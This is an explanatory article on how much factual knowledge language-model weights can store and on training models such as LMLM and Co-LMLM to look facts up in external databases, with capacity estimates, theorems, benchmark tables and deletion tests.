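The knowledge involved tends to be common rather than specific, and the curvature study offers some evidence that a model can keep such knowledge while losing rarer facts. On WinoGrande, a large collection of sentences in the style of Winograd's, the edited model's score fell only from 77.2 to 75.5 per cent, while closed-book recall lost between 14 and 26 per cent of its original score. Mahowald and colleagues warn that models can often pass WinoGrande by exploiting flaws in the test, so this is weak evidence that the edited model still had the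 relevant knowledge. The result is still consistent with Zhao and colleagues' decision to leave common knowledge in the weights.

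## How much space do facts take in a network's weights, and what does moving them out save?

In information theory, the minimum number of bits needed to store a fact depends on how many values it could have had. A fact with two equally likely values takes one bit, and each doubling of the number of values adds another, so a fact with V equally likely values takes log₂ V bits. Someone who knows only that Uppsala University is old might guess any year in a span of about 500, so its founding year takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. Knowing some Swedish history would narrow the span, but grammar and logic give no reason to choose 1477 over 1478. A system that always gets the year right has to store the remaining bits somewhere.

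An ordinary language model stores facts in its weights. Computers usually store each weight as a 16-bit number, but a weight holds far less than 16 bits of factual information.

### Bits per weight

In *The Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on artificial facts written as triples and measured how many the models could reproduce. The models stored about 2 bits of factual information per weight, even when the researchers rounded each weight to 8 bits, so much of a weight's precision isn't needed to store facts. At this rate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. Uppsala's founding year would take four or five weights on average, though a network doesn't set aside particular weights for each fact.

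Morris and colleagues later arrived at about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-type models. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026), they separated what a model memorises about its particular training data from what it learns in general. Their figure may be higher because memorised data need not be retrievable by asking a question. For facts that a user can ask about, 2 bits per weight is the more relevant figure.

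In theory, the number of weights needed to store F facts must grow at least in proportion to F · log F. The logarithm appears because a larger collection has more possible answers to choose between, so each fact takes more bits. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes feed-forward blocks that grow at this minimum rate, built by hand instead of trained to hold a chosen set of facts. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can use these blocks to recall facts.

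A model gets close to its capacity for storing facts only after training on each fact many times. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that capacity grows in proportion to model size, but memorising facts took hundreds of passes through the training data. It estimates that memorising every triple in Wikidata, a large public knowledge base, would require a model with 1 trillion weights trained for 100 passes. This estimate is very rough because the largest model in the experiments had 0.5 billion weights, 2,000 times fewer.

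Models need to see a fact repeatedly to learn it, so they are most likely to miss long-tail facts, which appear rarely in training text. If a small museum's founding date appears on only three web pages, a model may never store it, even with room to spare, whereas a database can store the date after receiving it once.

Networks also store redundant facts inefficiently. The same study found that a model could store them together only if they had the same direction and structure. A model might therefore use space once for the fact that a company's chief executive is a certain person, and again for the fact that this person runs the company. A database can use one triple to answer both who runs the company and which company the person runs.

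### Testing capacity on real models

Li cites an estimate, known as the Densing Law, that the capability packed into each weight doubles about every 3.5 months. By this estimate, a model with 7 billion weights in 2026 matches a 2023 model with 70 billion on common tests. Li argues that the law applies to skills such as reasoning and following instructions, because better designs and training methods can find more compact ways to carry them out, while an arbitrary fact such as a founding year has no more compact form.

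To test this, Li assembled 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't work out by reasoning. They fall into seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. Many ask what year an institution was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's research area and one real paper, system, employer or co-author. In the hardest tier, some of these scientists have only 10 to 50 citations. Six models of increasing size, from one with 0.5 billion weights to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, set the boundaries between tiers. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not.

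Li then tested 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to accuracy, and size alone explained 91 per cent of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.910). For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of weights predicted accuracy better than the number used for each token (R² of 0.67 compared with 0.41). The facts in these models therefore appear to take up space across all the experts.

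To measure progress over time, Li estimated how much accuracy rose each month at a given model size, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If facts were becoming as compact as skills, accuracy should have risen by 1.29 points a month. The estimate was 0.13 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so there was no detectable gain.

There may still have been some gain. At the top of the interval, about 4 points a year, a model could hold the same facts in a little over half as many weights after a year. Under the Densing Law, it would need less than a tenth as many. The number of weights needed for facts has clearly not fallen as fast as the number needed for skills, even if it has fallen slightly.

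The test is much less precise for estimating the size of an individual model. Its 90 per cent band runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose size is secret, the band is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion weights. Estimates for models this large are based on only two open models with more than 1 trillion weights.

The scoring also gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. The estimated size of Anthropic's Claude Opus falls from about 1.3 trillion weights for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes the fall to later versions declining more questions rather than being smaller. Letting a model reason before it answers also changes the result, by as much as 17.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. This is consistent with Gekhman and colleagues' results on recall.

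Li's selection of questions may also make the relationship between model size and recall look more regular than it is. Li dropped about 15 per cent of the candidate questions because a smaller boundary-setting model had answered them correctly where a larger one had failed. Li reasons that such questions are usually ambiguous, but dropping them also removes cases where the larger model recalled less.

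If skills keep becoming more compact and facts do not, facts will take up a growing share of any model that holds both. The argument for moving facts out would then strengthen as models improve.

### A proof about lookup

*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) proves one theorem about models that rely on their weights and another about models that can query a database. The theorems concern datasets that record the same kinds of attributes for every person, such as birthplace and occupation. A model has to answer every question about the dataset correctly.

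Suppose that there are n names, that attribute a has Vₐ possible values, and that a model has P weights of b bits each. Without a database, the model needs

P ≥ (n / b) · Σₐ log₂ Vₐ

The proof works by counting:

1. A model with P weights of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) different settings.
2. If every combination of values is possible, the number of possible datasets is (V₁ · V₂ · …)ⁿ.
3. Each setting produces one set of answers. A type of model that can learn any of the datasets must therefore have at least as many settings as there are datasets.
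4. Taking logarithms of both numbers gives the inequality.

The number of weights must therefore grow in proportion to the number of people. Houliston and colleagues add that b is realistically about 2, whatever the number format.

The second theorem shows that a transformer with at most eight layers can answer questions about any number of people if it can query the database. The proof describes such a network. Some of its components identify the attribute from the fixed wording around the name, as in "Where was … born?". The network writes the matching query and copies the name into it from the question. When the database returns a value, the network copies the value and the name into a sentence. None of these steps requires facts about the person to be stored in its weights, so adding people to the database does not require a larger network.

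The network grows with the number of attributes, by at most the square of that number, so a store with thousands of kinds of relation would need a larger network than one with four. The proof also assumes that questions follow fixed templates, that names appear exactly as in the database, and that the database is complete and correct. The construction could not handle a question about "the university in the Danish capital", because there is no name to copy. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training will produce them.

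The two theorems also differ in that the first counts the space every fact takes up in the model, while the second leaves out the space the database takes up. They show that facts can be moved out of the network, but not that moving them makes the whole system smaller.

*T1* (2025) presents a similar result for checking whether a + b = c. In its analysis, a nearly optimal learner without a tool must memorise an amount of information that grows with the cube of the problem's size, while a learner that can call a tool need not memorise any. The result is relevant here because removing narrowly used weights impaired arithmetic in Merullo and colleagues' experiment.

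Houliston and colleagues tested their theorems on very small transformers, with 2,000 to 600,000 weights. They invented people with four attributes each and looked for the smallest model that could recall at least 95 per cent of the facts. Without a database, each additional fact took about 8 more weights. The attributes had 7, 16,800, 213 and 100 possible values, so a fact contained 7.8 bits on average. That is roughly 1 bit per weight, half of Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

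Models with a database also memorised the answers when they had fewer than about 1,000 facts to learn from, and they did badly on databases they had not seen. With more facts, they learned a general way to write queries, and the model size they needed stopped growing.

The researchers also taught between 500 and 50,000 invented facts to existing models with up to 8 billion weights, then tested them on HellaSwag, which involves picking the most plausible continuation of a passage. Models that memorised the facts scored worse than before, especially the smaller ones, while models that learned to use the database kept nearly all of their ability. Given enough examples, the database models learned the query format in fewer than 20 training steps, though training could become unstable if it went on too long. The HellaSwag results are good evidence against adding large numbers of facts to a finished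 model. They are weaker evidence about facts that a model learns during its original training, alongside everything else.

### When the memory is too full

The counting theorem concerns perfect recall, whereas *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) examines how many errors a system must make if its memory is too small for the facts it has seen. The paper starts from the idea that a model can get a fact wrong even though the fact was in its training data, because the model has stored only a rough version.

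They imagine N possible questions, each with K equally likely answers. A learner sees the answers to M of them and can keep B bits in total. Its average error over all N questions is then

error ≥ (M/N) · δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) · (1 − 1/K)

The first part covers the facts the learner saw. In this part, δ(r) is the lowest possible error rate when the memory has r bits for each fact. The second part covers questions whose answers the learner never saw, so it can only guess.

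The value of δ comes from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with imperfect copies. To reproduce a long list of such answers with a share D of them wrong, a memory needs

R(D) = log₂ K − h(D) − D · log₂(K − 1)

bits per answer, where h(D) = −D · log₂ D − (1 − D) · log₂(1 − D). Perfect recall (D = 0) takes log₂ K bits per fact, while guessing takes none. A memory of B bits can carry at most B bits of information about M answers, or B/M for each, so δ(B/M) is the smallest D that this allowance permits.

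Wang and colleagues work through an example with 5,000 questions, 10 possible answers to each and a memory of 160 bits. Perfect recall of one answer takes 3.32 bits, so the memory has room for 48 answers.

| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Lowest error on facts seen | Lowest error on all 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.20 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |

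Overall error falls slightly as the learner sees more facts, but its recall of the facts it has seen becomes much less reliable. With 500 facts, the best possible memory gets about 174 right, without indicating which ones. A learner could instead store 48 facts perfectly and guess the other 452. It would get only about 93 right, including 45 by guessing, but it could decline questions about facts it hadn't stored. A training method that rewards only the number of correct answers would favour the first kind of memory, although the second is more useful to someone who needs to rely on the answers.

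The researchers looked for the same pattern in models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They gave each model a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that training changes while the original weights stay fixed, and taught it random pairs of names and digits. As the number of pairs rose, the models made more mistakes on pairs they had been taught. Larger adapters delayed this rise in mistakes. The models began to fail on reworded questions earlier than on questions in the original wording, which suggests that poorly stored facts are the first to depend on how a question is worded.

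These experiments agree with the direction of the theorem but don't test its formula, because nobody knows how many bits an adapter of a given size can hold. The theorem also concerns facts with no pattern, while real facts often follow from one another, which leaves a learner fewer to store. The founding years of 1,000 universities are enough to answer 499,500 questions about which of two universities is older. Wang and colleagues found that models could answer more questions before errors rose if the answers followed from a smaller set of facts. Reasoning therefore saves space too, though a system still needs a source for the founding years.

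### The storage arithmetic

Suppose a system must store 100 million facts of 20 bits each, enough to pick one of about a million possible values per fact. The facts contain 2 billion bits in total. If each weight holds 2 bits of factual information, the network needs 1 billion weights to store them. At 16 bits (2 bytes) of memory per weight, these take up 2 GB.

In a plain text file, the line "Uppsala University|founded|1477" takes 32 bytes, including the line break. If all the facts are about that long, the file is 3.2 GB. A vector index, which lets a model search by meaning instead of exact name, also needs a list of numbers for each fact. The 96 bytes per entry in the table match the compressed format that Feldman and colleagues used for the largest index of Co-LMLM, their model trained to look facts up.

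| Way of holding 100 million facts | Size |
|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum, 20 bits each | 0.25 GB |
| Network weights of 8 bits, at 2 bits of fact per weight | 1 GB |
| Network weights of 16 bits, at 2 bits of fact per weight | 2 GB |
| Uncompressed text, 32 bytes each | 3.2 GB |
| Vectors for searching, 96 bytes each, without the text | 9.6 GB |

Text takes more space than the network because it repeats names and relations in full, though ordinary compression would shrink it considerably. But the figures for weights assume that training has filled the network to capacity, which would take a great deal of repetition.

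Feldman and colleagues' largest index has 2.2 billion entries, covering Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages. Each entry starts as a vector of 960 numbers. The indexing software divides it into 96 pieces and replaces each piece with a one-byte code for the closest match in a list of typical pieces. At 96 bytes each, the vectors take up about 211 GB, not counting the text of the answers or the identifiers that link vectors to answers. The language model that uses the index has 360 million weights, which take up 0.72 GB at 16 bits each, so the vectors alone need nearly 300 times as much space as the model.

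By the same arithmetic, a network could hold 2.2 billion facts of 20 bits in 22 billion weights, or 44 GB, about a fifth of the size of the index. The comparison is rough because the index probably repeats many facts, once for each page that mentions them, and some entries are phrases with more than 20 bits.

Moving facts out of the weights saves space and computation in the most expensive part of the system, though the facts may take up just as many bytes in total, or several times more. Neural networks generally run on accelerators, such as graphics chips, whose fast memory is expensive and limited. An ordinary model uses every weight for every token, so a billion weights full of facts add about 2 billion arithmetic operations per token, even when the model is writing a recipe that needs none of those facts. An external store needs computation only when the model queries it, and it can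 use cheaper memory or a disk.

Mixture-of-experts models save some of this computation without an external store, but their idle weights usually still occupy accelerator memory because the model may use them for the next token.

The hardware needed for external storage depends on the kind of store. A text file or a database of triples works well on a disk. Searching billions of vectors quickly is more demanding, and Feldman and colleagues compressed their vectors to 96 bytes each so that the index would fit in memory. A server with more than 200 GB of ordinary memory is easy to obtain, but a phone has room only for the 0.72 GB model, not for that much memory.

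### What a lookup costs

A model that uses a store has to form a query, wait for the search and read the result before it can start writing, which a model that answers from its weights can do at once. Feldman and colleagues measured how long it takes to form the query. Their model uses its own internal activity as the query, which takes one additional step of the network, or about 2.2 milliseconds. A version that writes out its query as a question takes 28.6 milliseconds, mostly because it has to generate about 13 more tokens. Neither figure includes the search, whose speed depends mainly on where the index is stored.

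These delays add up when a sentence contains several facts. In one sample, the model wrote that *Mary's Ankle* is a 1920 American silent comedy film directed by Lloyd Ingraham, and it made separate lookups for the year, the type of film and the director. Each result also lengthens the text the model has to process from then on.

The index only has to be built once, but building it takes a lot of computation. For Co-LMLM, one program has to mark the facts in every document, and then the language model has to process the whole collection to produce a vector for each fact. Because the vectors come from the model's internal activity, they may no longer match its queries after further training. Feldman and colleagues leave open how to adapt an index to a model that has changed. A database of triples avoids this problem because its entries don't depend on any model's weights, but the model has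 to write its queries out in words.

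## How can a model be trained to look facts up instead of memorising them?

Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting facts as well as grammar, so both end up in its weights. To keep facts out, developers have to stop rewarding the model for predicting them and teach it to look them up instead. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues at Cornell University did both from the start of training to build their limited memory language model (LMLM), described in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (ICLR 2026).

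Researchers had attached stores to language models before, but not to keep facts out of the weights. kNN-LM (2020) searches a store for earlier examples similar to the current text and mixes the words that followed them into the model's own predictions. REALM, from the same year, trains a search component together with the language model. RETRO (2022) adds layers that read retrieved chunks of text. Searching during training may reduce how much a model memorises, but in all three designs the network still learns to predict the facts. Zhao and colleagues also object that nearest-neighbour models like kNN-LM search at every token, whether or not a fact is needed. These designs remain a standard point of comparison. *Mixture-of-Memories* (October 2026), for example, builds a kNN-LM store from Wikipedia to compare with its own method.

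### Turning a sentence into a lookup

Zhao and colleagues illustrate their method with the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769." Before training, an annotator program inserts a lookup just before the fact:

Napoleon was born on [look up: Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

The words before the arrow are the query, and the date after it is the value that the database should return. The program also adds the triple (Napoleon, Birth Date, August 15, 1769) to the database. One pass over the whole training corpus produces both the annotated text and the database. *KARLA* instead starts from a knowledge base that the user already has.

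The annotator is itself a language model with 8 billion weights. It was trained on a small sample of documents annotated by GPT-4o, a much larger model. GPT-4o had the whole passage as input, so it sometimes wrote queries that depended on a later sentence. A model that writes from left to right could not have produced such queries. To filter the annotations, the researchers trained another model to predict the queries from the preceding text, and discarded the 10% that it predicted least well.

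The finished database has 54.6 million triples, with 9.5 million different entities and 8.5 million different relations. There are so many relations partly because nobody fixed a list in advance, so the same relation can appear under several names. A model may query Napoleon's "Birthday" when the database has his "Birth Date". The search program therefore converts the query into a vector and returns the value of the triple whose vector is most similar. If no triple is similar enough, it returns "unknown".

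### Leaving the facts out of the loss

The model trains on the annotated text by predicting each next token as usual, but some tokens don't count. The loss is

L = − Σ mₜ · log P(token t | all earlier tokens)

where mₜ is 0 for the tokens of a returned value and for the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for all other tokens. This technique is called loss masking. It treats the parts of the Napoleon sentence as follows:

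| Part of the text | What supplies it when the model is in use | Counts in training? |
|---|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | The model | Yes |
| Marker that opens the lookup | The model | Yes |
| Query: Napoleon, Birth Date | The model | Yes |
| Marker that asks for the result | The model | Yes |
| Returned value: August 15, 1769 | The database | No |
| Marker that closes the lookup | The program running the model | No |
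| "August 15, 1769" in the sentence | The model, by copying | Yes |

The masked tokens stay in the model's input but add nothing to the loss, so training never teaches the model to produce the date where the database should supply it. The loss does include the date when it appears again in the sentence, but by then the model can copy it from the lookup result, which is much easier to learn than millions of separate dates. The loss also includes the query, so the model learns to look up a birth date when a sentence is about to state one.

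When the model is in use, it writes ordinary text until it produces the opening marker and a query. The program then searches the database and inserts the result, and the model continues from there.

Researchers can check that masking works by tracking how well a model predicts the returned values during training. Zhao and colleagues did this with invented facts. The loss on these values stayed high with masking but fell quickly under ordinary training, a sign that the model was memorising them.

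### How well LMLM works

The researchers trained models with 124 to 382 million weights on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For each LMLM, they also trained an ordinary model of the same design on the same text without lookups, so the comparison is clean, at least in terms of training text.

Perplexity on Wikipedia articles outside the training set was lower for LMLM at every size. For the largest model, it fell from 7.7 to 6.3. This figure excludes the lookups, so the model benefits from facts the database supplied, with no penalty for how well it predicted the query. A stricter version includes the query predictions, and LMLM still did better, with a perplexity of 6.1. Predicting that a sentence needs Napoleon's birth date is evidently easier than predicting the date. For the 6.3 figure, however, the researchers fixed where lookups occurred, so it doesn't test whether the model can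 choose when to make one.

Three benchmarks measured factual accuracy. For FactScore, a model writes short biographies, and the score is the share of individual claims that a trusted source supports. For T-REx, the model completes a factual statement, such as one giving a person's occupation. The version of PopQA used here covers only subjects whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month.

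| Model | Weights | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 382 million | 14.0% | 52.0% | 22.7% |
| LMLM | 382 million | 31.9% | 58.1% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 34.0% | 60.5% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 40.3% | 67.3% | 29.4% |

LMLM came close to Llama 2 7B, a Meta model about 18 times its size, on two tests and far surpassed it on PopQA. This is what one would expect if large models mainly lack long-tail facts. The comparison somewhat favours LMLM, because its training text and database both come from Wikipedia, which the tests also rely on heavily, whereas Llama 2 learned from much broader text. LMLM also had help deciding when to look things up. In the biography test, the researchers raised the probability of the lookup markers, and in T-REx they forced a lookup where the missing word belonged.

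A sample biography shows both the benefit and a weakness. When asked about the footballer Ko Itakura, the ordinary model with 382 million weights described an album by a Japanese singer. The LMLM of the same size identified him as a defender in Japan's national team and looked up his date and place of birth. It then queried the database for the year he joined his club. The database returned the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale, but the model wrote "2013". It had learned to copy returned values, but its training hadn't covered what to do when a value didn't fit. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the LMLM doesn't yet handle failed lookups well.

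In a manual check of 50 lookups from T-REx, 64 per cent matched exactly. In 18 per cent, the statement gave too little context to form a good query, and in 10 per cent the database lacked the fact. Most of the rest involved ambiguous names or relations. One possible remedy is to let the model write only queries that exist in the database, but this lowered the largest model's FactScore from 31.9 to 23.5 per cent.

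### What is left in the weights

With its database switched off, the largest LMLM scored 12.8 per cent on FactScore and 38.5 per cent on T-REx, lower than the ordinary model on both. Masking had clearly kept many facts out of the weights, but some remained. Some T-REx answers are easy to guess, since only so many occupations could complete "is an Indian …", but the model completed too many statements for guessing to explain them all. Zhao and colleagues accept that some factual knowledge remains, and say that a model needs some of it to write useful queries.

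Separation doesn't seem to have harmed the model's use of language. On five multiple-choice tests of common sense and basic understanding, the largest LMLM averaged 37.8 per cent and the ordinary model 37.7 per cent. But guessing would score 30.7 per cent, so there was little room for a difference to show between models this small.

The researchers also tested how many facts are worth moving. They ranked the facts by how much a lookup helped the model predict the text. A lookup helped a great deal with the supervisor of the astronomer Elsa van Dien's thesis, but hardly at all with the location of Kagoshima District, Kagoshima, which is in Kagoshima Prefecture. They then trained models with 176 million weights that looked up only the most useful part of the list:

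| Share of facts looked up | FactScore | Perplexity, counting queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.1% | 8.50 |
| 25% | 17.2% | 7.71 |
| 50% | 26.1% | 7.43 |
| 75% | 27.1% | 7.19 |
| 90% | 29.2% | 6.98 |
| 100% | 30.6% | 6.70 |

Looking up more facts always raised FactScore, but looking up half the facts gave over three quarters of the gain. A developer who wanted faster responses could leave the easier facts in the weights and lose relatively little accuracy.

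LMLM takes longer to train and to run than an ordinary model. The largest version took 1.7 times as much computation to train as its ordinary counterpart, mostly because the lookups lengthen the text. In use, it needed 21.1 milliseconds per token instead of 9.5. Annotating the corpus took about 1.5 times as much computation as training the ordinary model, so LMLM took over three times as much in total. The comparisons hold the amount of text constant, not the amount of computation, and an ordinary model trained with three times the computation might have closed part of the gap. Still, other models can reuse the annotated corpus, and extra training alone seems unlikely to take a model this small from 22.7 to 50.8 per cent on PopQA, when the larger Llama 3.1 8B reached only 29.4.

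### Deleting and changing facts

Facts in a database are much easier to delete than facts in weights. TOFU, a standard test of deletion, uses 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. A model learns about all of them and then has to forget some, in this case 5 per cent. Ideally, it then behaves as if it had never seen those authors but is otherwise unchanged.

TOFU measures forgetting with a statistical test that compares the edited model with one trained without data about the deleted authors. If the p-value is above 0.05, the test has not detected a difference between the two models. A separate utility score measures how well the edited model retains what it should still know, including facts about the remaining authors, real authors and the world in general.

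Most deletion methods train the model further to undo what it learned. LMLM only needs someone to delete the entries from the database.

| Method | Utility | Forgetting (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Training without the deleted authors | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| SimNPO (further training) | 0.58 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| NPO (further training) | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| LMLM method added to an existing model | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| LMLM trained from scratch | 0.43 | 0.70 |

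NPO made the model forget, but other knowledge was lost too. SimNPO kept the model useful but failed to make it forget. Both versions of LMLM passed the forgetting test, and deleting the entries didn't lower their utility. The version trained from scratch scored 0.43 on utility because it was weaker to begin with. It had 382 million weights, and the models in the other rows had about 1 billion. Part of the utility score also depends on the probabilities a model assigns to answers, which aren't directly comparable between LMLM and the others.

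TOFU makes deletion easier than it would be in practice. Its facts are invented, so no model can have learned them elsewhere, and Zhao and colleagues assumed the database contained all of them. A real person's date of birth may appear in hundreds of documents. The system's owner would have to find every database entry that states or implies it, and any mention the annotator missed could still have been stored in the model's weights.

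The researchers tested changes to facts as well as deletions. On questions that need several facts in a row, they altered database entries and checked whether the model's answers changed to match. LMLM gave the right new answer to 69.6 per cent of the questions, compared with 61.8 per cent for the best earlier method, which used a model with 7 billion weights. For this test LMLM used the benchmark's own database, which was complete and correct, so the result shows how it performs with an ideal database.

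### Co-LMLM: free text and wordless queries

LMLM is limited in what it can look up because every fact has to fit into a triple and every query has to name an entity and a relation. In July 2026, Feldman and colleagues, including several of LMLM's designers, replaced both requirements in Co-LMLM. A fact can now be any short stretch of text, such as "25 medals in total", with a link to the document it came from, and the model doesn't write its queries in words.

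To look something up, the model produces a single marker token. This token has a hidden state, the list of numbers in the network's last layer from which the model would normally calculate the next token. The program uses this list as a query to search the index for the entry with the most similar vector. It then inserts that entry's text and a closing marker, and the model continues. If no entry is similar enough, the model continues without a lookup. Because the hidden state depends on everything written so far, it can carry more context than a query like "Napoleon, Birth Date".

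An untrained network's hidden states would be useless for this search, so the model has to learn to produce similar hidden states whenever it needs the same fact. Feldman and colleagues train it using questions that an annotator writes for each fact in the training text, such as "When was Napoleon born?" The same network converts each question into a vector. A contrastive loss then trains the network to match each fact marker with the question that fact answers rather than any other.

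Suppose that a training batch has B facts. Let fᵢ be the vector at the marker for fact i, and qᵢ the vector for its question, both scaled to length 1, so that their product fᵢ · qᵢ measures how similar they are. The loss uses two quantities for each fact:

a(i) = log [ exp(fᵢ · qᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(fᵢ · qₖ / τ) ]

b(i) = log [ exp(qᵢ · fᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(qᵢ · fₖ / τ) ]

contrastive loss = −(1 / 2B) · Σᵢ [ a(i) + b(i) ]

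The fraction in a(i) is the probability of picking the right question for a marker out of all the questions in the batch, and the fraction in b(i) is the probability of picking the right marker for a question. The constant τ, here 0.07, controls how much small differences in similarity matter. In a batch of two, if a marker has a similarity of 0.8 to its own question and 0.5 to the other, the probability of a correct match is 98.6 per cent. If the similarities are 0.6 and 0.5, it falls to about 81 per cent. Training raises these probabilities, which moves matching vectors closer together and the rest further apart.

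The total loss is

total loss = next-token loss + 0.25 · contrastive loss

where the next-token loss leaves out the inserted facts, as in LMLM. The text inside a lookup may also be worded differently from the sentence that follows, for instance "May 21, 1925" before "21 May 1925". This teaches the model to fit a retrieved fact into its own sentence.

The questions are used only in training. Each vector in the index is the finished model's hidden state at a fact marker in the corpus, so a query finds a place in another document where the same fact came next. Training on the questions makes this possible. If two articles are both about to give Napoleon's date of birth, it has pulled both vectors towards the same kind of question, and so towards each other.

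### What Co-LMLM gained

Feldman and colleagues trained models with 135 million and 360 million weights on Wikipedia, and another 360-million-weight model on both Wikipedia and 90 billion tokens of educational web pages. For a fair comparison, they also rebuilt the original LMLM with the same network design and better annotations. All the models with lookups in the table below used stores built from Wikipedia, with about 240 million entries for Co-LMLM and about 145 million for the rebuilt LMLM. The tests now include the TriviaQA quiz and SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short questions chosen for their difficulty.

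| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt LMLM, 360 million, Wikipedia | 15.6% | 26.6% | 5.6% | 47.4% | 22.9% |
| Co-LMLM, 360 million, Wikipedia | 31.4% | 46.5% | 21.2% | 47.4% | 34.2% |
| Ordinary model, 360 million, with web data | 18.6% | 18.9% | 1.3% | 50.5% | 11.9% |
| Co-LMLM, 360 million, with web data | 36.9% | 50.6% | 21.7% | 54.5% | 33.3% |
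| The same Co-LMLM with lookup switched off | 9.2% | 17.3% | 0.5% | 33.3% | 16.2% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 45.1% | 24.0% | 2.1% | 57.2% | 17.5% |

Co-LMLM with web data answered 21.7 per cent of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly. The matched ordinary model answered 1.3 per cent correctly, and Co-LMLM with lookup switched off answered 0.5 per cent, so nearly all of Co-LMLM's correct answers depended on the store. SmolLM2, an ordinary model with nearly five times as many weights and far more training, had memorised many of the better-known facts but few of the obscure ones. It did better than Co-LMLM on TriviaQA and T-REx but much worse on the other tests.

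Oddly, Co-LMLM still scored higher than the ordinary model on FactScore with lookup switched off, 16.2 per cent against 11.9. Feldman and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps a model that can't look up details makes vaguer claims, which are more often true.

Another version of Co-LMLM was trained to write each query as a question in plain English instead of using a wordless query. It scored 7.5 per cent on SimpleQA Verified, about a third of Co-LMLM's score, and 15.4 per cent on TriviaQA. Most of Co-LMLM's improvement on these tests therefore seems to come from its wordless queries rather than from storing facts as free text.

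Co-LMLM also had lower perplexity than ordinary models when its store covered the subject of the text. On articles from Simple English Wikipedia, whose facts are mostly in the store, the version with 360 million weights trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 10.5, compared with 14.0 for its ordinary counterpart. Co-LMLM did poorly on web pages when its store was built only from Wikipedia. With facts from the web added, the web-trained version had lower perplexity than a SmolLM2 model of the same size trained on about 40 times as much text.

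Co-LMLM's general understanding of language was about as good as the ordinary model's. On the same five multiple-choice tests as before, the web-trained Co-LMLM averaged 55.1 per cent and the ordinary model 55.0. Because these scores are well above guessing, they are better evidence than LMLM's that separation does no harm. When both were trained only on Wikipedia, Co-LMLM scored slightly lower than the ordinary model, with 40.6 per cent against 41.8. Co-LMLM also passed the TOFU forgetting test when the researchers deleted entries from its store.

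### The comparison with Claude and GPT

Feldman and colleagues point out that Co-LMLM's score of 21.7 per cent on SimpleQA Verified is in line with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and higher than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the public leaderboard. The comparison with these commercial general-purpose models is easy to misread, because the test measures something different for Co-LMLM.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) designed *SimpleQA Verified* to measure what models can recall from their weights. They ran it without search or other tools, and selected questions partly because leading models had got them wrong. The leaderboard scores for gpt-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore measure how well they remember obscure facts, while Co-LMLM could look the answers up. A fairer comparison for a model with a store is with models that were given tools. Those performed nearly perfectly, so Co-LMLM's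 21.7 per cent is low. Missing facts are probably not the main reason, since the test's reference sources are largely encyclopedias and Co-LMLM's store came from Wikipedia.

Claude's score also reflects caution. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 64 per cent of the questions when asked plainly, so it could have answered at most 36 per cent correctly. When Epoch AI later told models that a guess was better than "I don't know", the average share of declined questions fell from 15 per cent to under 1 per cent. Gpt-4o-mini is a small model by commercial standards, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* attributes its low score on the original test to smaller models usually knowing less about the world.

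The result shows how much a store can add to a very small model. The evidence that such a model matches Claude Sonnet 4.5 is limited to short questions about obscure facts, when Claude has to answer from memory.

### Why lookups fail

Co-LMLM's mistakes come mostly from finding the wrong fact, and hardly ever from misusing the right one. Feldman and colleagues examined the web-trained model's answers to 100 PopQA questions, of which 45 were wrong:

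| Cause of the error | Number |
|---|---|
| The model made a lookup but got the wrong fact | 32 |
| The model never looked up what the question asked for | 12 |
| The model got the right fact but didn't state it | 1 |

Some of the wrong facts came from ambiguous questions. At least five books are called *Rage*. When asked who wrote it, the model retrieved Bob Woodward, who wrote one of them, but the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman. Other errors were search failures. When asked who directed a film called *The Photo*, the model retrieved a cinematographer and then a photographic magazine from Québec. It also missed a lookup when asked who wrote the screenplay for the film *Mary's Ankle*, as none of its three lookups was for the screenwriter.

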